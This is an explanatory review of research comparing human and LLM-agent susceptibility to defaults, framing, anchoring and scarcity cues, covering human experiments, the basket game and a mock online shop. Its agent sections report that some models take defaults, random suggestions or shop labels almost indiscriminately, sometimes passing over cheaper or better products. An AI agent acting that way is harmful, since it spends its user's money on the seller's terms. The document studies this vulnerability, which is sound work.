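# Do language model agents inherit human susceptibility to defaults and framing?

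## What are defaults, anchors, frames and scarcity cues, and what do they do to people?

Choice architecture is the way options are arranged, labelled and presented. Psychologists and economists have studied its effects on people for about half a century, and software now makes choices in the same settings. Suppose a person asks an AI shopping agent to send flowers to a friend without stating a delivery preference. The agent picks a bouquet and reaches a checkout page that offers standard and premium delivery. Premium costs more, and the shop has already selected it. If the agent continues to payment, the user buys premium delivery without anyone having compared it with the standard option.

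An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM), the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that takes actions over several steps to carry out a user's request. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran such agents in a mock online shop for *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. The model receives the request in ordinary language, along with the code for the visible part of the web page. It writes out some reasoning and a short memory note, then issues one of nine commands, such as clicking, scrolling or typing into a field. It then reads the updated page and repeats the cycle until a product is in the cart or it has taken ten actions.

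Tests of bias in language models are often simpler than the situations agents face. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) uses 30,000 generated tests, each a management question in two versions that differ in the wording meant to trigger a bias. The model picks an answer from a list, and its choice has no further consequences. An agent at a checkout encounters the cue on a page among prices, reviews and buttons, and the user's request doesn't identify delivery as something to decide. The agent's click also spends someone else's money. A result from one setting may therefore not hold in the other.

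The ticked delivery box is a default, the option that takes effect unless the chooser picks another. The closely related status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is the current state of affairs. Anchoring is the effect of an earlier number on a later estimate, as when a crossed-out price of $80 raises a shopper's idea of what a $50 bouquet is worth. A framing effect is a change in choice when the same facts are worded differently, for example as gains or as losses. A scarcity cue is a message that stock is limited, and an urgency cue is a message that time to act is limited. All of these can serve as nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised that term, which they used for any choice architecture that predictably shifts behaviour without forbidding options or much changing the incentives. A dark pattern is an interface that steers users into something they did not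 intend.

### The status quo and the default

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, ran the first controlled experiments on the status quo, with 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. In one question, students chose among four ways for a safety commission to divide its budget between safer cars and safer highways. Some students read a neutral version. Others read that the commission already used one of the four splits, and the researchers varied which one. When a 70–30 split in favour of cars was current policy, 52 percent of students chose it, compared with 18 percent in the neutral version and 16 percent when another split was current.

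Few options moved as much as that one. Pooling the answers to six such questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser fitted a straight line:

share as status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × share in the neutral version

On this line, labeling an option as the status quo raises the share of people who pick it from 50 percent to about 59 percent, or from 10 percent to about 25 percent, so unpopular options gain the most. In the debriefing, students readily accepted that the group had shown the bias but tended to doubt that they would fall for it themselves.

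A status quo can also work much like an anchor. In another question, students set a town's water allocation during a drought, knowing what the previous commissioner had allowed. They allocated 153,000 acre-feet on average when the earlier figure was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000.

More than thirty years later, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two samples of just over 300 Americans each, and registered their plans in advance. The bias reappeared for the safety budget, investments and job offers, but largely not for the colour of a new car. Pilli and Nallur (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, had a chatbot present 756 people with the three scenarios in which the bias had reappeared. After a simple preliminary task, the results matched the earlier studies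 in two of the three.

In all these questionnaires people still had to mark "keep things as they are", whereas a true default takes effect if they do nothing. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, a pooled analysis of 58 default studies with 73,675 participants found a strong effect on average. When people had two options, they chose the preselected one 27 percent more. But White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, points out that many of these studies found no effect or a negative one, and that chance could not explain about 98 percent of the variation between studies. The average is therefore not enough to predict what a particular default will do.

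### Anchors and frames

In the best-known anchoring experiment, from 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw a 10 and 45 in the group that saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The experiment is persuasive because the spin of a wheel provides no evidence about the United Nations.

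The standard example of framing is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Participants chose between two programmes to combat a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72 percent chose the first programme, whose outcome was certain. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22 percent chose the certain option, although the outcomes and probabilities were the same in both versions.

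Both effects held up in a large replication. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested 6,344 people in 36 samples and measured effects in Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The disease problem produced a *d* of 0.60, about half the original 1.13, and the effect was statistically significant in 86 percent of the samples. Anchoring was significant in every sample on all four questions, which included the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, and the effects were larger than in the original anchoring study.

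The replication repeated a later experiment, not the one with the wheel. In the later experiment, the researchers supplied a number along with the question. Participants may take such a number as a hint, and relying on it is not obviously a mistake. The replication shows that anchoring is robust, but it is weaker evidence that people rely on numbers they know to be random.

### Scarcity, and nudges outside the laboratory

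The human data on scarcity messages on shopping pages that are most useful for comparison with agents come from Cherep and colleagues, but they are limited. The team recruited 30 people as a matched human baseline, meaning people tested on the same task and materials as the models. Each person made 50 choices between the same pairs of products that the agents saw. In most trials, one of the two products carried one of ten short messages. Two of these were about scarcity or urgency: that the product was a limited edition, or that it was available only for the next hour.

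On average, the ten messages raised a product's chance of selection by 9.9 percentage points. Most of that increase appears to come from one expert-approval message, which called the product the top pick of the review site Wirecutter. The average does not show that scarcity had any effect on these 30 people.

Nudges have even smaller effects when governments use them at scale. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) analysed 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including all the trials run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that apply behavioural research to public services. A typical trial tested whether rewording a letter or email led more recipients to do what it encouraged, such as re-enrolling in a savings plan. The average gain was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for similar trials in academic journals. DellaVigna and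 Linos attribute about 70 percent of that gap to selective publication, made worse by low statistical power. Small trials often go unpublished unless their results are striking.

The 1.4-point figure is a poor benchmark for defaults, however. DellaVigna and Linos (2020) explain in the working-paper version that they excluded default changes from the main analysis, and that such changes tend to have larger effects. Comparing an agent's response to a ticked box with that figure would understate how susceptible people are to defaults.

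### Measuring susceptibility

Comparing people with models requires a common measure. Susceptibility is how much a cue changes the probability of choosing the option it favours, the target:

susceptibility = P(choose target with cue) − P(choose target without cue)

In an invented example, an agent buys bouquet A in 50 of 100 trials without a label and in 90 of 100 when A is labeled "best seller". Its susceptibility is the difference, 40 percentage points. Some studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds of a choice are the probability of making it divided by the probability of not making it. Here the odds rise from 1 (50/50) to 9 (90/10), so the odds ratio is 9.

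Percentage points and odds ratios can give quite different impressions. The 50-point swing in the disease problem corresponds to an odds ratio of about 9, but so does a rise from 1 percent to 8.3 percent, which changes only about seven choices in a hundred. Percentage points show how many purchases the cue affects, but an option already chosen 95 percent of the time can gain no more than 5 points. A susceptibility figure is therefore hard to interpret without the starting rate.

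The measured size of a status quo effect also depends on the comparison condition. On Samuelson and Zeckhauser's fitted line, an option in an evenly matched pair is chosen by about 59 percent of people when it is the status quo, 50 percent in the neutral version and about 41 percent when its rival is the status quo. The same choices therefore give an effect of 8.5 points when compared with the neutral version and 17 points when compared with the version that favours the rival.

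Researchers can also mistake the effect of something else on the page for the effect of a cue. Counterbalancing guards against this by giving the cue to each option, and each position, equally often, so that other differences cancel out. Cherep and colleagues tested every pair of products in three versions, with the message on neither product, on the first, or on the second. For one of their models, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 Nano, viewing a product first raised its chance of selection by 89 percentage points, while the messages had almost no effect (0.5 points). If the researchers had always put the message on the first product, it would have appeared to decide nearly every choice this model made.

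In their classic study of status quo bias, Samuelson and Zeckhauser made each option the status quo in turn, but they always listed the status quo option first. Some of the effect they found could have been a preference for the first option listed. Xiao and colleagues randomized the order and still found the bias in three of four scenarios, so position cannot account for all of it.

### When following a cue is reasonable

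A shift in choices does not by itself show that the chooser made a mistake, because the cue may carry useful information. A default may be a recommendation from someone who knows what most customers need. A best-seller label may signal quality, because many buyers have already compared the options. Following a cue is an error only if the cue carries no information relevant to the chooser's aim, or if following it leads to a worse result.

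Xiao and colleagues review similar arguments that sticking with the status quo can be rational, because switching often takes money or effort, the alternatives are uncertain, and the current option has worked so far. Their results partly fit these arguments. The bias was weakest for the choice of car colour, where switching only requires telling the dealer and the buyer knows exactly what will arrive. People have much more reason to suspect hidden drawbacks in a new job in another town. But people still favoured the portfolio they had inherited when the investment question stated that taxes and commissions on any change were insignificant. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rational arguments alone don't fully explain the bias.

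If the friend's birthday is tomorrow and standard delivery takes three days, the agent buying flowers should choose premium delivery. An agent that reads the delivery times will do so whichever box the shop has ticked. If both options arrive on time, keeping premium wastes the user's money. An experimenter can test whether the tick influences the agent by moving the tick and changing nothing else. If the choice follows the tick, the agent is responding to presentation, unless it has grounds to treat the tick as advice.

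The ten messages in the mock shop vary in this respect. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" changes what the customer gets for the money, so it is hardly a nudge by Thaler and Sunstein's definition, yet it counts towards the same average as "limited edition". A one-hour limit, if true, is a reason to decide soon but not to prefer that product. Customer ratings fall in between. They contain information, but Cherep and colleagues cite research in which ratings correlated poorly with more objective measures of quality.

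The results are hardest to interpret when the researchers gave both products the same rating and price. The agent then has little else to go on, so a best-seller label is a sensible tie-breaker, and following it every time may not harm the user. But if the products are identical and the labelled one is more expensive, an agent that follows the label makes its user overpay.

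## Do agents keep the default or current option more often than people do?

The closest comparison between agents and people on defaults comes from *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, in which Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) gave 14 language models a game that psychologists had designed for people. Seven of the models took the default more often than people did, and four of those took it every time. An earlier preprint on eight of the models is titled *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025). Whether "hypersensitive" is the right word depends on what the default was worth, and in this game taking it was usually sensible.

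### The basket game

Frederick Callaway, Mathew Hardy and Thomas Griffiths built the game for people in *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents* (2023). The player sees a table in which each column is a basket and each row is a type of prize with a stated value in points. A cell holds the number of prizes of that type in that basket, which ranges from 0 to 10 and averages 5. All the numbers start out hidden. The player may open cells one at a time, usually for 2 points each, and then picks one basket:

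net earnings = sum of (prize value × number of prizes in the chosen basket) − cost of opened cells

In an example from the instructions, an A prize is worth 23 points and a B prize 7. A player spends 6 points to open three cells, then picks a basket with five A prizes and four B prizes. The prizes are worth 5 × 23 + 4 × 7 = 143 points, so the player nets 137.

The prize values in a game always add up to 30, so a basket picked without opening any cells is worth 30 × 5 = 150 points on average. Opening all 25 cells of a five-by-five table uses 50 points. Playing well means opening the few cells most likely to change the decision and then stopping. Cherep and colleagues put the best achievable average at about 184 points. Human players earned one cent per 30 points, so playing perfectly would have earned them just over a cent more per game than picking blind.

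The fee for opening a cell stands in for the effort of thinking. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020) explain the reasoning in *Optimal nudging* with a related game. They assume that people weigh the benefit of considering an option further against the mental effort it takes. Nobody can observe that effort in an ordinary choice, so the game represents each step of thought as a click with a fee. In their model, the player has a belief about every hidden value, and each click reveals one of those values. A player can come close to optimal play by treating each click as the last before the choice and clicking only if the expected improvement in the choice exceeds the fee. On this view, a nudge changes which facts take little effort to learn.

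For the models, Cherep and colleagues wrote the table as text, with question marks in the hidden cells. The models could call functions to open a cell, choose a basket, and accept or decline a default. They received almost the same instructions as the people, and the same quiz and practice rounds. Each model played 300 to 340 games per type of nudge under each style of prompt. The data on people come from the original experiments.

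In the default games, the player could take a recommended basket before opening anything. This basket always had the most prizes in total, and players were truthfully told that it was recommended because it pays the most when the prizes are equally valuable. A player who declined went on as usual and could still choose that basket later.

In the suggestion games, a message pointed to a randomly chosen basket and revealed its highest prize count for free, such as eight A prizes in basket 6. An early suggestion appeared at the start. A late suggestion appeared after the player had provisionally chosen a basket, and it added a new basket to the table.

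For what they call information highlighting, the researchers deducted 1 point for opening a cell in one randomly chosen row and 3 points for opening a cell in any other row. In the last set of games, six cells were open from the start, and the researchers varied which six.

The table gives the rates for the first three nudges from the journal version.

| What the player did | People | Models that differed from people |
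|---|---|---|
| Chose the default basket | 88% | 94–100% (seven models) |
| Chose the basket in an early suggestion | 35% | Higher in at least eight models |
| Chose the basket in a late suggestion | 25% | 42–77% in many models, but 13% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7% in o3 Mini |
| Opened the discounted row first although another prize was worth more | 57% | 83–100% (eight models) |

### Was taking the default a mistake?

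People chose the default basket 88 percent of the time when it was offered, and chose the same basket 51 percent of the time in games without an offer, a susceptibility of 37 percentage points. With the offer, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3 Mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it 100 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 Mini 99 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Flash 94 percent. Since people chose it 88 percent of the time, no model could exceed them by more than 12 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the largest increase, 65 points, largely because it chose that basket only 34 percent of the time without the offer.

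The stronger reasoning models did not differ significantly from people. These were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. All five date from 2025, and their makers have since released more capable models.

The exact earnings that Cherep and colleagues report in the preprint make near-total acceptance look fairly sensible. People averaged 160.9 points without the default and 174.9 with it. The four models that always took the default all earned 179.54 points, presumably because they all accepted the offer and opened nothing in every game. Blind acceptance therefore earns roughly that much. This is only about 4 points below the best achievable average and nearly 5 points above what people earned with the same offer, although the difference from people is not statistically significant.

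The gain was largest for the model that played worst on its own. Without the default, GPT-4o Mini averaged 143 points, less than it would have earned by picking baskets at random, because it used so many points opening cells. It earned almost 37 points more by accepting the default every time. A player who searches badly has good reason to rely on a recommendation more than one who searches well, so people's rate of 88 percent is not the correct rate for every model.

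Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that the default improved payoffs on average, but they object that the models often gained by accepting defaults indiscriminately rather than by using information selectively. A model that accepts every default will also accept a bad one, and a score of 179.54 does not show that risk.

The preprint reports that people accepted the default at similar rates whether or not it was the best basket. This is unsurprising, since the offer came before they had opened any cells. They could, however, see the value of each prize. If five prizes are worth 6 points each, the basket with the most prizes is certain to be the best. If one prize is worth 26 points and the other four are worth 1 each, the total count is a much weaker guide, and opening the five cells in the valuable row, for 10 points, would nearly determine which basket is best. A careful player would therefore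 accept the default less often as the prize values became more unequal. A model with a 100 percent acceptance rate did not adjust in this way, although it lost little in a game where the default was usually good.

The headline rate also combines choices made in different ways, because it counts a default basket chosen at any point in the game. In the preprint, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined the offer every time unless the prompt included examples of human play. It still ended up with the default basket in about nine games out of ten, close to the rate for people. Whether this model appears susceptible to the default therefore depends on whether one looks at its answers to the offer or its final choices.

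Models chose the default less often when they reasoned longer. At minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 chose the default basket in 99 percent of games. At medium effort, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet all chose it less often than people did, though for GPT-5 the change from minimal to medium effort multiplied the cost by about 100. Choosing the default less often does not necessarily improve results. GPT-5 averaged 167 points when no default was offered, about 12 fewer than it would earn by always accepting the default, so it benefits from declining only if it picks the right games to decline in.

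The recommended basket also required an explicit yes or no, which a true default does not. The experiment therefore measures the response to good advice with a stated reason, and inertia has little effect on the result. Preselected boxes on web pages test inertia more directly.

### Random suggestions and discounted rows

The suggestion games are a better test of excessive compliance, because the researchers drew the suggested basket at random. A player who ignored the message would still choose the suggested basket 17 percent of the time, because there were six baskets. People chose the early suggestion in 35 percent of games. In the preprint, all eight models chose it much more often, from 62 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 99 percent for Claude 3 Haiku.

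Some of this compliance was reasonable, because the message disclosed a real number that was sometimes worth acting on. If an A prize is worth 19 points, a basket with eight of them is worth at least 152 points, more than the average basket. If the prize is worth 1 point, the same message reveals little about the basket's total. A player who takes the suggested basket 99 percent of the time can't be distinguishing between these cases.

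Following the suggestions lowered the models' earnings. In the preprint, GPT-4o averaged 171.4 points without a suggestion, and people averaged 171.0. With an early suggestion, people averaged 172.1, but none of the eight models reached 159. The early suggestion therefore reduced GPT-4o's average by at least 12 points, while people's average barely changed. In the journal version, which includes newer models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 did as well as people when the game contained suggestions.

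Accepting a late suggestion meant giving up a basket already chosen, so the switching rates show how readily agents abandon their current option. People switched in 25 percent of games. Many models switched more often, in 42 to 77 percent of games, and according to the preprint, some of them often traded a better basket for a worse one. Several others switched clearly less often than people, including o3 Mini at 7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 13 percent. GPT-5 also switched in only 13 percent of games when its reasoning effort was minimal or low.

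The human rate for late suggestions is less certain than the others. The preprint reports 34 percent, which differs from the later version's figure even though both use the same experiments with people. A change in statistical method may explain the difference. The difference matters little when comparing people with a model that switches three times out of four, but a model that switches 42 percent of the time looks much closer to people if the preprint's figure is used.

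Cherep and colleagues treat a large gap between early and late acceptance as a sign of instability, because they hold that timing does not change a suggestion's value. This seems too strict. Accepting an early suggestion spares a player the search, while a player who receives a late one has already searched and knows something about the alternative. People also accepted late suggestions less often. But o3 Mini's drop was oddly large, from well above the human rate to 7 percent.

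The discounts tested whether players adjusted when a cue was unhelpful. People opened the discounted row first in 94 percent of games when the discount was on the most valuable prize, and in 57 percent when it was on another prize. Eight models barely adjusted. When the discount was on another prize, GPT-4o still opened the discounted row first in 83 percent of games, GPT-5 Mini in 95 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro in all of them. GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people.

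The models followed a cue that pointed to less useful information, but this was not always an error. "Less useful" is defined only by the value of the prize and ignores the points spent on looking. Suppose the discounted prize is worth 13 points and the best one 16. A cell in the discounted row then gives the player almost as much useful information for a third of the points, so it is a good place to start. Starting there is a mistake when the discounted prize is worth 1 or 2 points, and a model that always starts there will sometimes make that mistake.

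Those mistakes had little effect on scores, because a wasted first look loses only one point and the player can move on to a better row. In the preprint, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 165.2 points without a discount and 175.1 with one, a gain of about 10 points, the same as people's. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 Mini also followed the discount too readily but still earned about as much as people, within the margin of error. The results with unhelpful discounts are good evidence that these models adjusted less to the value of information, but weak evidence that this made their choices worse.

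"Hypersensitive" doesn't fit every model. GPT-3.5 Turbo opened the discounted row first in only 24 percent of the games where that was the right place to start, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 1 percent, though both almost always took the default. A model can respond strongly to one kind of cue and barely to another, so its response to defaults does not predict its response to discounts.

Dolan (2026) reported the findings for a general audience in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*. The word "misleading" fits the random suggestions but not the default, which was good advice. Cherep told Dolan that people often confuse agents' sensitivity to nudges with a weakness to deliberate attacks. He said developers may be able to detect and remove an attack, but nudges will always be part of the settings in which agents choose.

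### How the models searched

How the models gathered information helps explain why they relied on cues. Cherep and colleagues compared how many cells people and models opened before choosing. They measured the difference with *D*, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The models differed significantly from people in nearly all comparisons, and in most of these *D* was between 0.27 and 0.98.

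GPT-3.5 Turbo usually chose a basket without opening any cells and earned about as much as a random pick would, whereas GPT-4o Mini often opened entire rows or columns. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku favoured the columns on the left, and Claude 3 Haiku also tended to open cells along the diagonal, although position carries no information in this game. People spread their clicks evenly across the table.

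Two common remedies had limited success. Telling models to reason step by step changed their searches very little. After being shown 12 games played by people, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3 Mini opened closer to the number of cells that people did in the preprint's default games (*D* between 0.16 and 0.34). But they remained sensitive to nudges, so searching more like people was evidently not enough to make them respond to recommendations as people do.

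The games with six open cells tested whether models could use good information once they had it. Three of the cells were always random. The other three were also random, were the most extreme values in the table, or were the ones that a model of human decision-making identified as most useful. The number of open cells never changed, so a player could gain only by using what they contained. People earned 163, 170 and 175 points in the three versions, GPT-5 earned 172, 177 and 180, and o3 Mini earned 168, 174 and 180. GPT-4o Mini stayed between 130 and 138. o3 Mini was thus better than people at turning useful facts into points, even though it took every default and opened the discounted row first in 93 percent of the unhelpful cases.

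### When an option is merely the current one

The recommended basket came with a reason to choose it, whereas the current option in a test of status quo bias has little in its favour beyond already being in place. The cleanest design uses two versions of the same question, one describing option A as current and the other describing option B as current. The bias is how much more often people or models choose an option when it is current than when the other option is.

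Malberg and colleagues included a test of this kind in their 2024 battery of management questions. For most of their biases, they turned the two answers a model gave into a score:

score = *k* × (answer 1 − answer 2) / larger of the two answers

The answers are positions on a scale, and *k* is +1 or −1 depending on the order of the options. If a model answers 6 to one version and 3 to the other, the score is +0.5 or −0.5, depending on *k*. A positive score means the model is biased in the direction people typically are, and a model that answers at random scores about zero on average.

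Most of the 30 biases were positive across the 20 models. Status quo bias was one of only two with a strongly negative average, which on this test means a preference for change. The other was the disposition effect, investors' tendency to sell assets that have risen and keep those that have fallen. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and the questions cast them as managers facing a decision. Asking a manager to decide about a policy may itself suggest that something should change. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that language models simply absorb a preference for the status quo from human text.

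In the more recent *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) asked whether models can imitate people's status quo choices. They first collected choices from 1,100 people. A chatbot presented one of three questions from Samuelson and Zeckhauser's study, on a safety budget, an inherited investment or a college job, each reduced to two options. In the budget question, 51 percent of people chose to give 60 percent of the money to car safety when that was current policy, compared with 14 percent when an even split was current, a difference of 37 points. After a more demanding chat with mental arithmetic and something to memorise, the difference was 32 points.

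Pilli and Nallur then simulated each participant with a GPT model. They gave it the person's age, sex, nationality and similar details, along with the chat up to the question, and asked it to answer as that person. They used three versions of the instructions. In the mildest, they told the model that it was a participant in a study. In the next, they asked it to answer as naturally as a human would, and in the strongest, they told it to be highly susceptible to biases, including status quo bias.

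With the two milder instructions, GPT-4.1 showed a significant effect in the same four of six cases as people did. GPT-5 matched people less well. With the mildest instruction, none of its biases matched one that Pilli and Nallur had found in people. With the strongest instruction, GPT-4.1 showed a large bias in all six cases. Pilli and Nallur conclude that the models, especially the GPT-4.1 family, can reproduce the human bias at the group level.

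There are reasons to doubt that conclusion. Matching people on whether an effect is significant says nothing about its size, and the sizes were often far apart. Pilli and Nallur measure them with Cohen's *h*, a distance between two proportions:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

The maximum value of *h* is about 3.14. In the job question after a simple chat, *h* was 0.46 for people and 2.78 for GPT-4.1, which was told only that it was a participant.

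A more serious problem is that the published effect sizes for people do not match the published choice rates. In the budget question, the swap comparison is between 51 and 14 percent, which gives an *h* of 0.83, but the paper reports 0.79. The reported figure matches a comparison between 51 and 86 percent, the rates at which people kept each split when it was the current one. The gap between those rates mostly reflects how popular each split was, so it would be large even if nobody was attached to the status quo and could be zero even if everybody was strongly attached to it. The values reported for the other two questions are consistent with the same calculation.

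In Pilli and Nallur's table for the investment question, 74 percent of people chose the moderate-risk investment when they had inherited it, and 22 percent chose it when they had inherited the high-risk one. Unless the table has the two options reversed, that is a shift of 52 points toward the inherited option, the largest of the three. This would contradict their report of no status quo effect (*h* = 0.09) and agree with Xiao and colleagues, who found the bias in this scenario.

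The same doubt applies to the simulated participants. If GPT-4.1's 2.78 in the job question comes from a proper swap comparison, the model almost always kept its current job. If it comes from the calculation used for the human figures, the model almost always chose the same college, wherever it was working, which would not be status quo bias. A model could easily favour College A every time, because College A is described as very prestigious and College B as low in prestige.

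GPT-4.1's predictions of individual people's choices also suggest coarse imitation. Its score, a measure of how often its predictions were right, was at best 0.69 and fell only slightly when Pilli and Nallur replaced the person's side of the chat with random text. The model was using the question and hardly anything about the person. All of these results also come from models that were role-playing, whereas an agent that shops for a user has no instruction to answer as a 25-year-old in a psychology study would.

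### Preferring not to act

Keeping a default can also reflect a reluctance to act. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by failing to act. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on a set of dilemmas. When a rule against doing harm conflicted with a better overall outcome, the models usually endorsed inaction, and more strongly than people did.

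A follow-up experiment found that most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice reversed when the researchers reworded the question so that "no" meant acting. People did not show this pattern. A test that always asks "Should I do it?" therefore cannot distinguish a preference for inaction from a tendency to answer "no".

The same ambiguity could arise at a checkout. An agent that leans towards "no" would keep premium delivery if asked "Switch to standard?" and drop it if asked "Keep premium?". But the basket game suggests that moral dilemmas are a poor guide to how agents answer at a checkout. Four of the 14 models said yes every time they were asked whether they wanted to choose the recommended basket.

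## Do scarcity and urgency messages sway shopping agents?

Scarcity messages sway some shopping agents, but generally less than best-seller labels or expert endorsements do, and some models avoid products that are running out. Most experiments test only whether the message changes which product an agent picks. Shops also use these messages to make people buy now instead of later, and a test of that effect gave more worrying results.

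### Ten messages in a mock shop

Cherep and colleagues tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials in their mock online shop. Their software, ABxLab, sits between a website and the agent and edits each page before the agent reads it. In each trial, the agent had two products of the same kind open in separate tabs, with instructions to add the best one to the cart. In most trials, the software inserted one of the ten messages under one product's title.

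The ordinary pairs differed in price by up to 50 percent and in customer rating by up to 10 points out of 100. The researchers chose pairs with equal ratings for a second set of trials, and also made the prices equal for a third. The table gives the average effect of the ten messages, in percentage points, on seven of the models and on people.

| | Ordinary pairs | Same rating | Same rating and price |
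|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8.8 | 18.7 | 25.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| People | 9.9 | not tested | not tested |

The 30 people in the study saw only the ordinary pairs, so their 9.9 points should be compared with the first column. Eight of the 17 models in that column responded more than people did, by up to 37.2 points in total, and nine responded less. Cherep and colleagues write that agents' biases "exceed human susceptibility across all measured dimensions", but for the messages that is true of only about half the models.

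A product that is chosen half the time without a message can gain at most 50 points from one. The figure of 62.1 exceeds that limit because the analysis compares the product that has the message with its rival in the same trial, which doubles the effect, as it did for the status quo effect. Compared with no message, GPT-4o's gain is about 31 points and people's is about 5.

Most models responded more strongly to the messages when the products differed less in rating and price. On ordinary pairs, o3 chose mainly by rating, and the higher-rated product gained 77.6 points. When ratings were equal, it chose mainly by price, and the cheaper product gained 83.3 points. The message had a large effect only when both were equal. Cherep and colleagues interpret this as a ranked set of rules, with rating first, then price, then the message. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the messages moved choices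 by more than 30 points even when ratings and prices differed, so these two models probably passed over a cheaper or better-rated product in some of those trials.

The table does not separate the effects of the two scarcity messages, the one-hour limit and "limited edition". Averaged across models, the Wirecutter endorsement always had the largest effect, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and the best-seller label, so neither scarcity message ranked higher than fourth. Both can at least break a tie, because all ten messages had a statistically significant effect when ratings and prices were equal.

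The published figures also allow a rough estimate for ordinary pairs. In these pairs, the free-product offer added 37 to 42 points, depending on the type of product, while all ten messages together averaged about 15. The Wirecutter endorsement had a larger effect than the offer, so the other eight messages averaged at most about 9 points. Both scarcity messages are among those eight, though either could be above or below the average.

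People responded weakly to prices and ratings as well as to the messages. A lower price made them 9.4 points more likely to choose a product and a higher rating 5 points, but neither effect was statistically significant. They may have chosen by the products' features or by their own tastes, which an agent shopping for a stranger does not have. They may therefore have responded weakly to the messages because they were paying attention to other things, not because they were especially resistant to persuasion.

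A smaller experiment with six models and three products per trial supports the idea that messages have less influence when better information is available. The messages had an effect of 25.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 24.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only a statistically insignificant 4.9 for o3. Having the highest rating had an effect of 98.0 points for o3.

### A stated preference works like a switch

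In the trials above, the agent had no information about its user. For six of the models, Cherep and colleagues also added a sentence about the user's preferences. One version said the user distrusted expert recommendations, and another said the user valued them highly. Other versions described a tight budget, a willingness to pay more, or greater or lesser interest in customer ratings.

These sentences about the user changed the models' choices almost completely. When the user distrusted experts, the effect of the messages nearly disappeared and occasionally reversed. When the user valued experts, the models almost always followed the message and largely ignored price and rating. When the user had a tight budget, the models chose mainly on price. On the project's website, Cherep and colleagues describe such preferences as acting "almost like hard rules".

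This is partly what a user would want. Someone who distrusts expert recommendations does not want an agent that follows them. But a person who says "I'm on a tight budget" rarely means that a saving of a few cents should outweigh a much better rating. When users stated no preference, the models also tended to treat price as a yes-or-no matter, so once a product was clearly cheaper, a further price cut added little to its chance of selection.

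The experiment doesn't show that a user can cancel the effect of scarcity messages in the same way. The sentence that weakened the messages' effect was about experts, and none of the sentences mentioned limited stock or deadlines.

### What a cue is worth in money

If an agent picks a "limited edition" bouquet 95 percent of the time when both bouquets cost $50, it might be breaking a tie, or it might be willing to pay $60 for the labeled one. Choices at equal prices can't show which. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) distinguish the two by raising the price of the product with the cue until the agent picks it only half the time. They call the extra cost at that point the cue's price-equivalent.

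Researchers showed a model two products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and specifications, and asked which it would recommend. One description ended with an extra sentence, such as "Only a few left in stock." The researchers then raised that product's price to 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 and 26 percent above the other's. At each price, the model chose 24 times between the headphones in each of six pairs. The researchers counterbalanced which product had the sentence and the order in which the two appeared.

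If *g* is the extra price and *S*(*g*) is the share of choices that the product with the cue wins at that price, then:

price-equivalent = the smallest *g* at which *S*(*g*) ≤ ½

The exact point usually falls between two of the tested prices, so the researchers draw a straight line between them:

price-equivalent = *g*₁ + (*S*₁ − 0.5) / (*S*₁ − *S*₂) × (*g*₂ − *g*₁)

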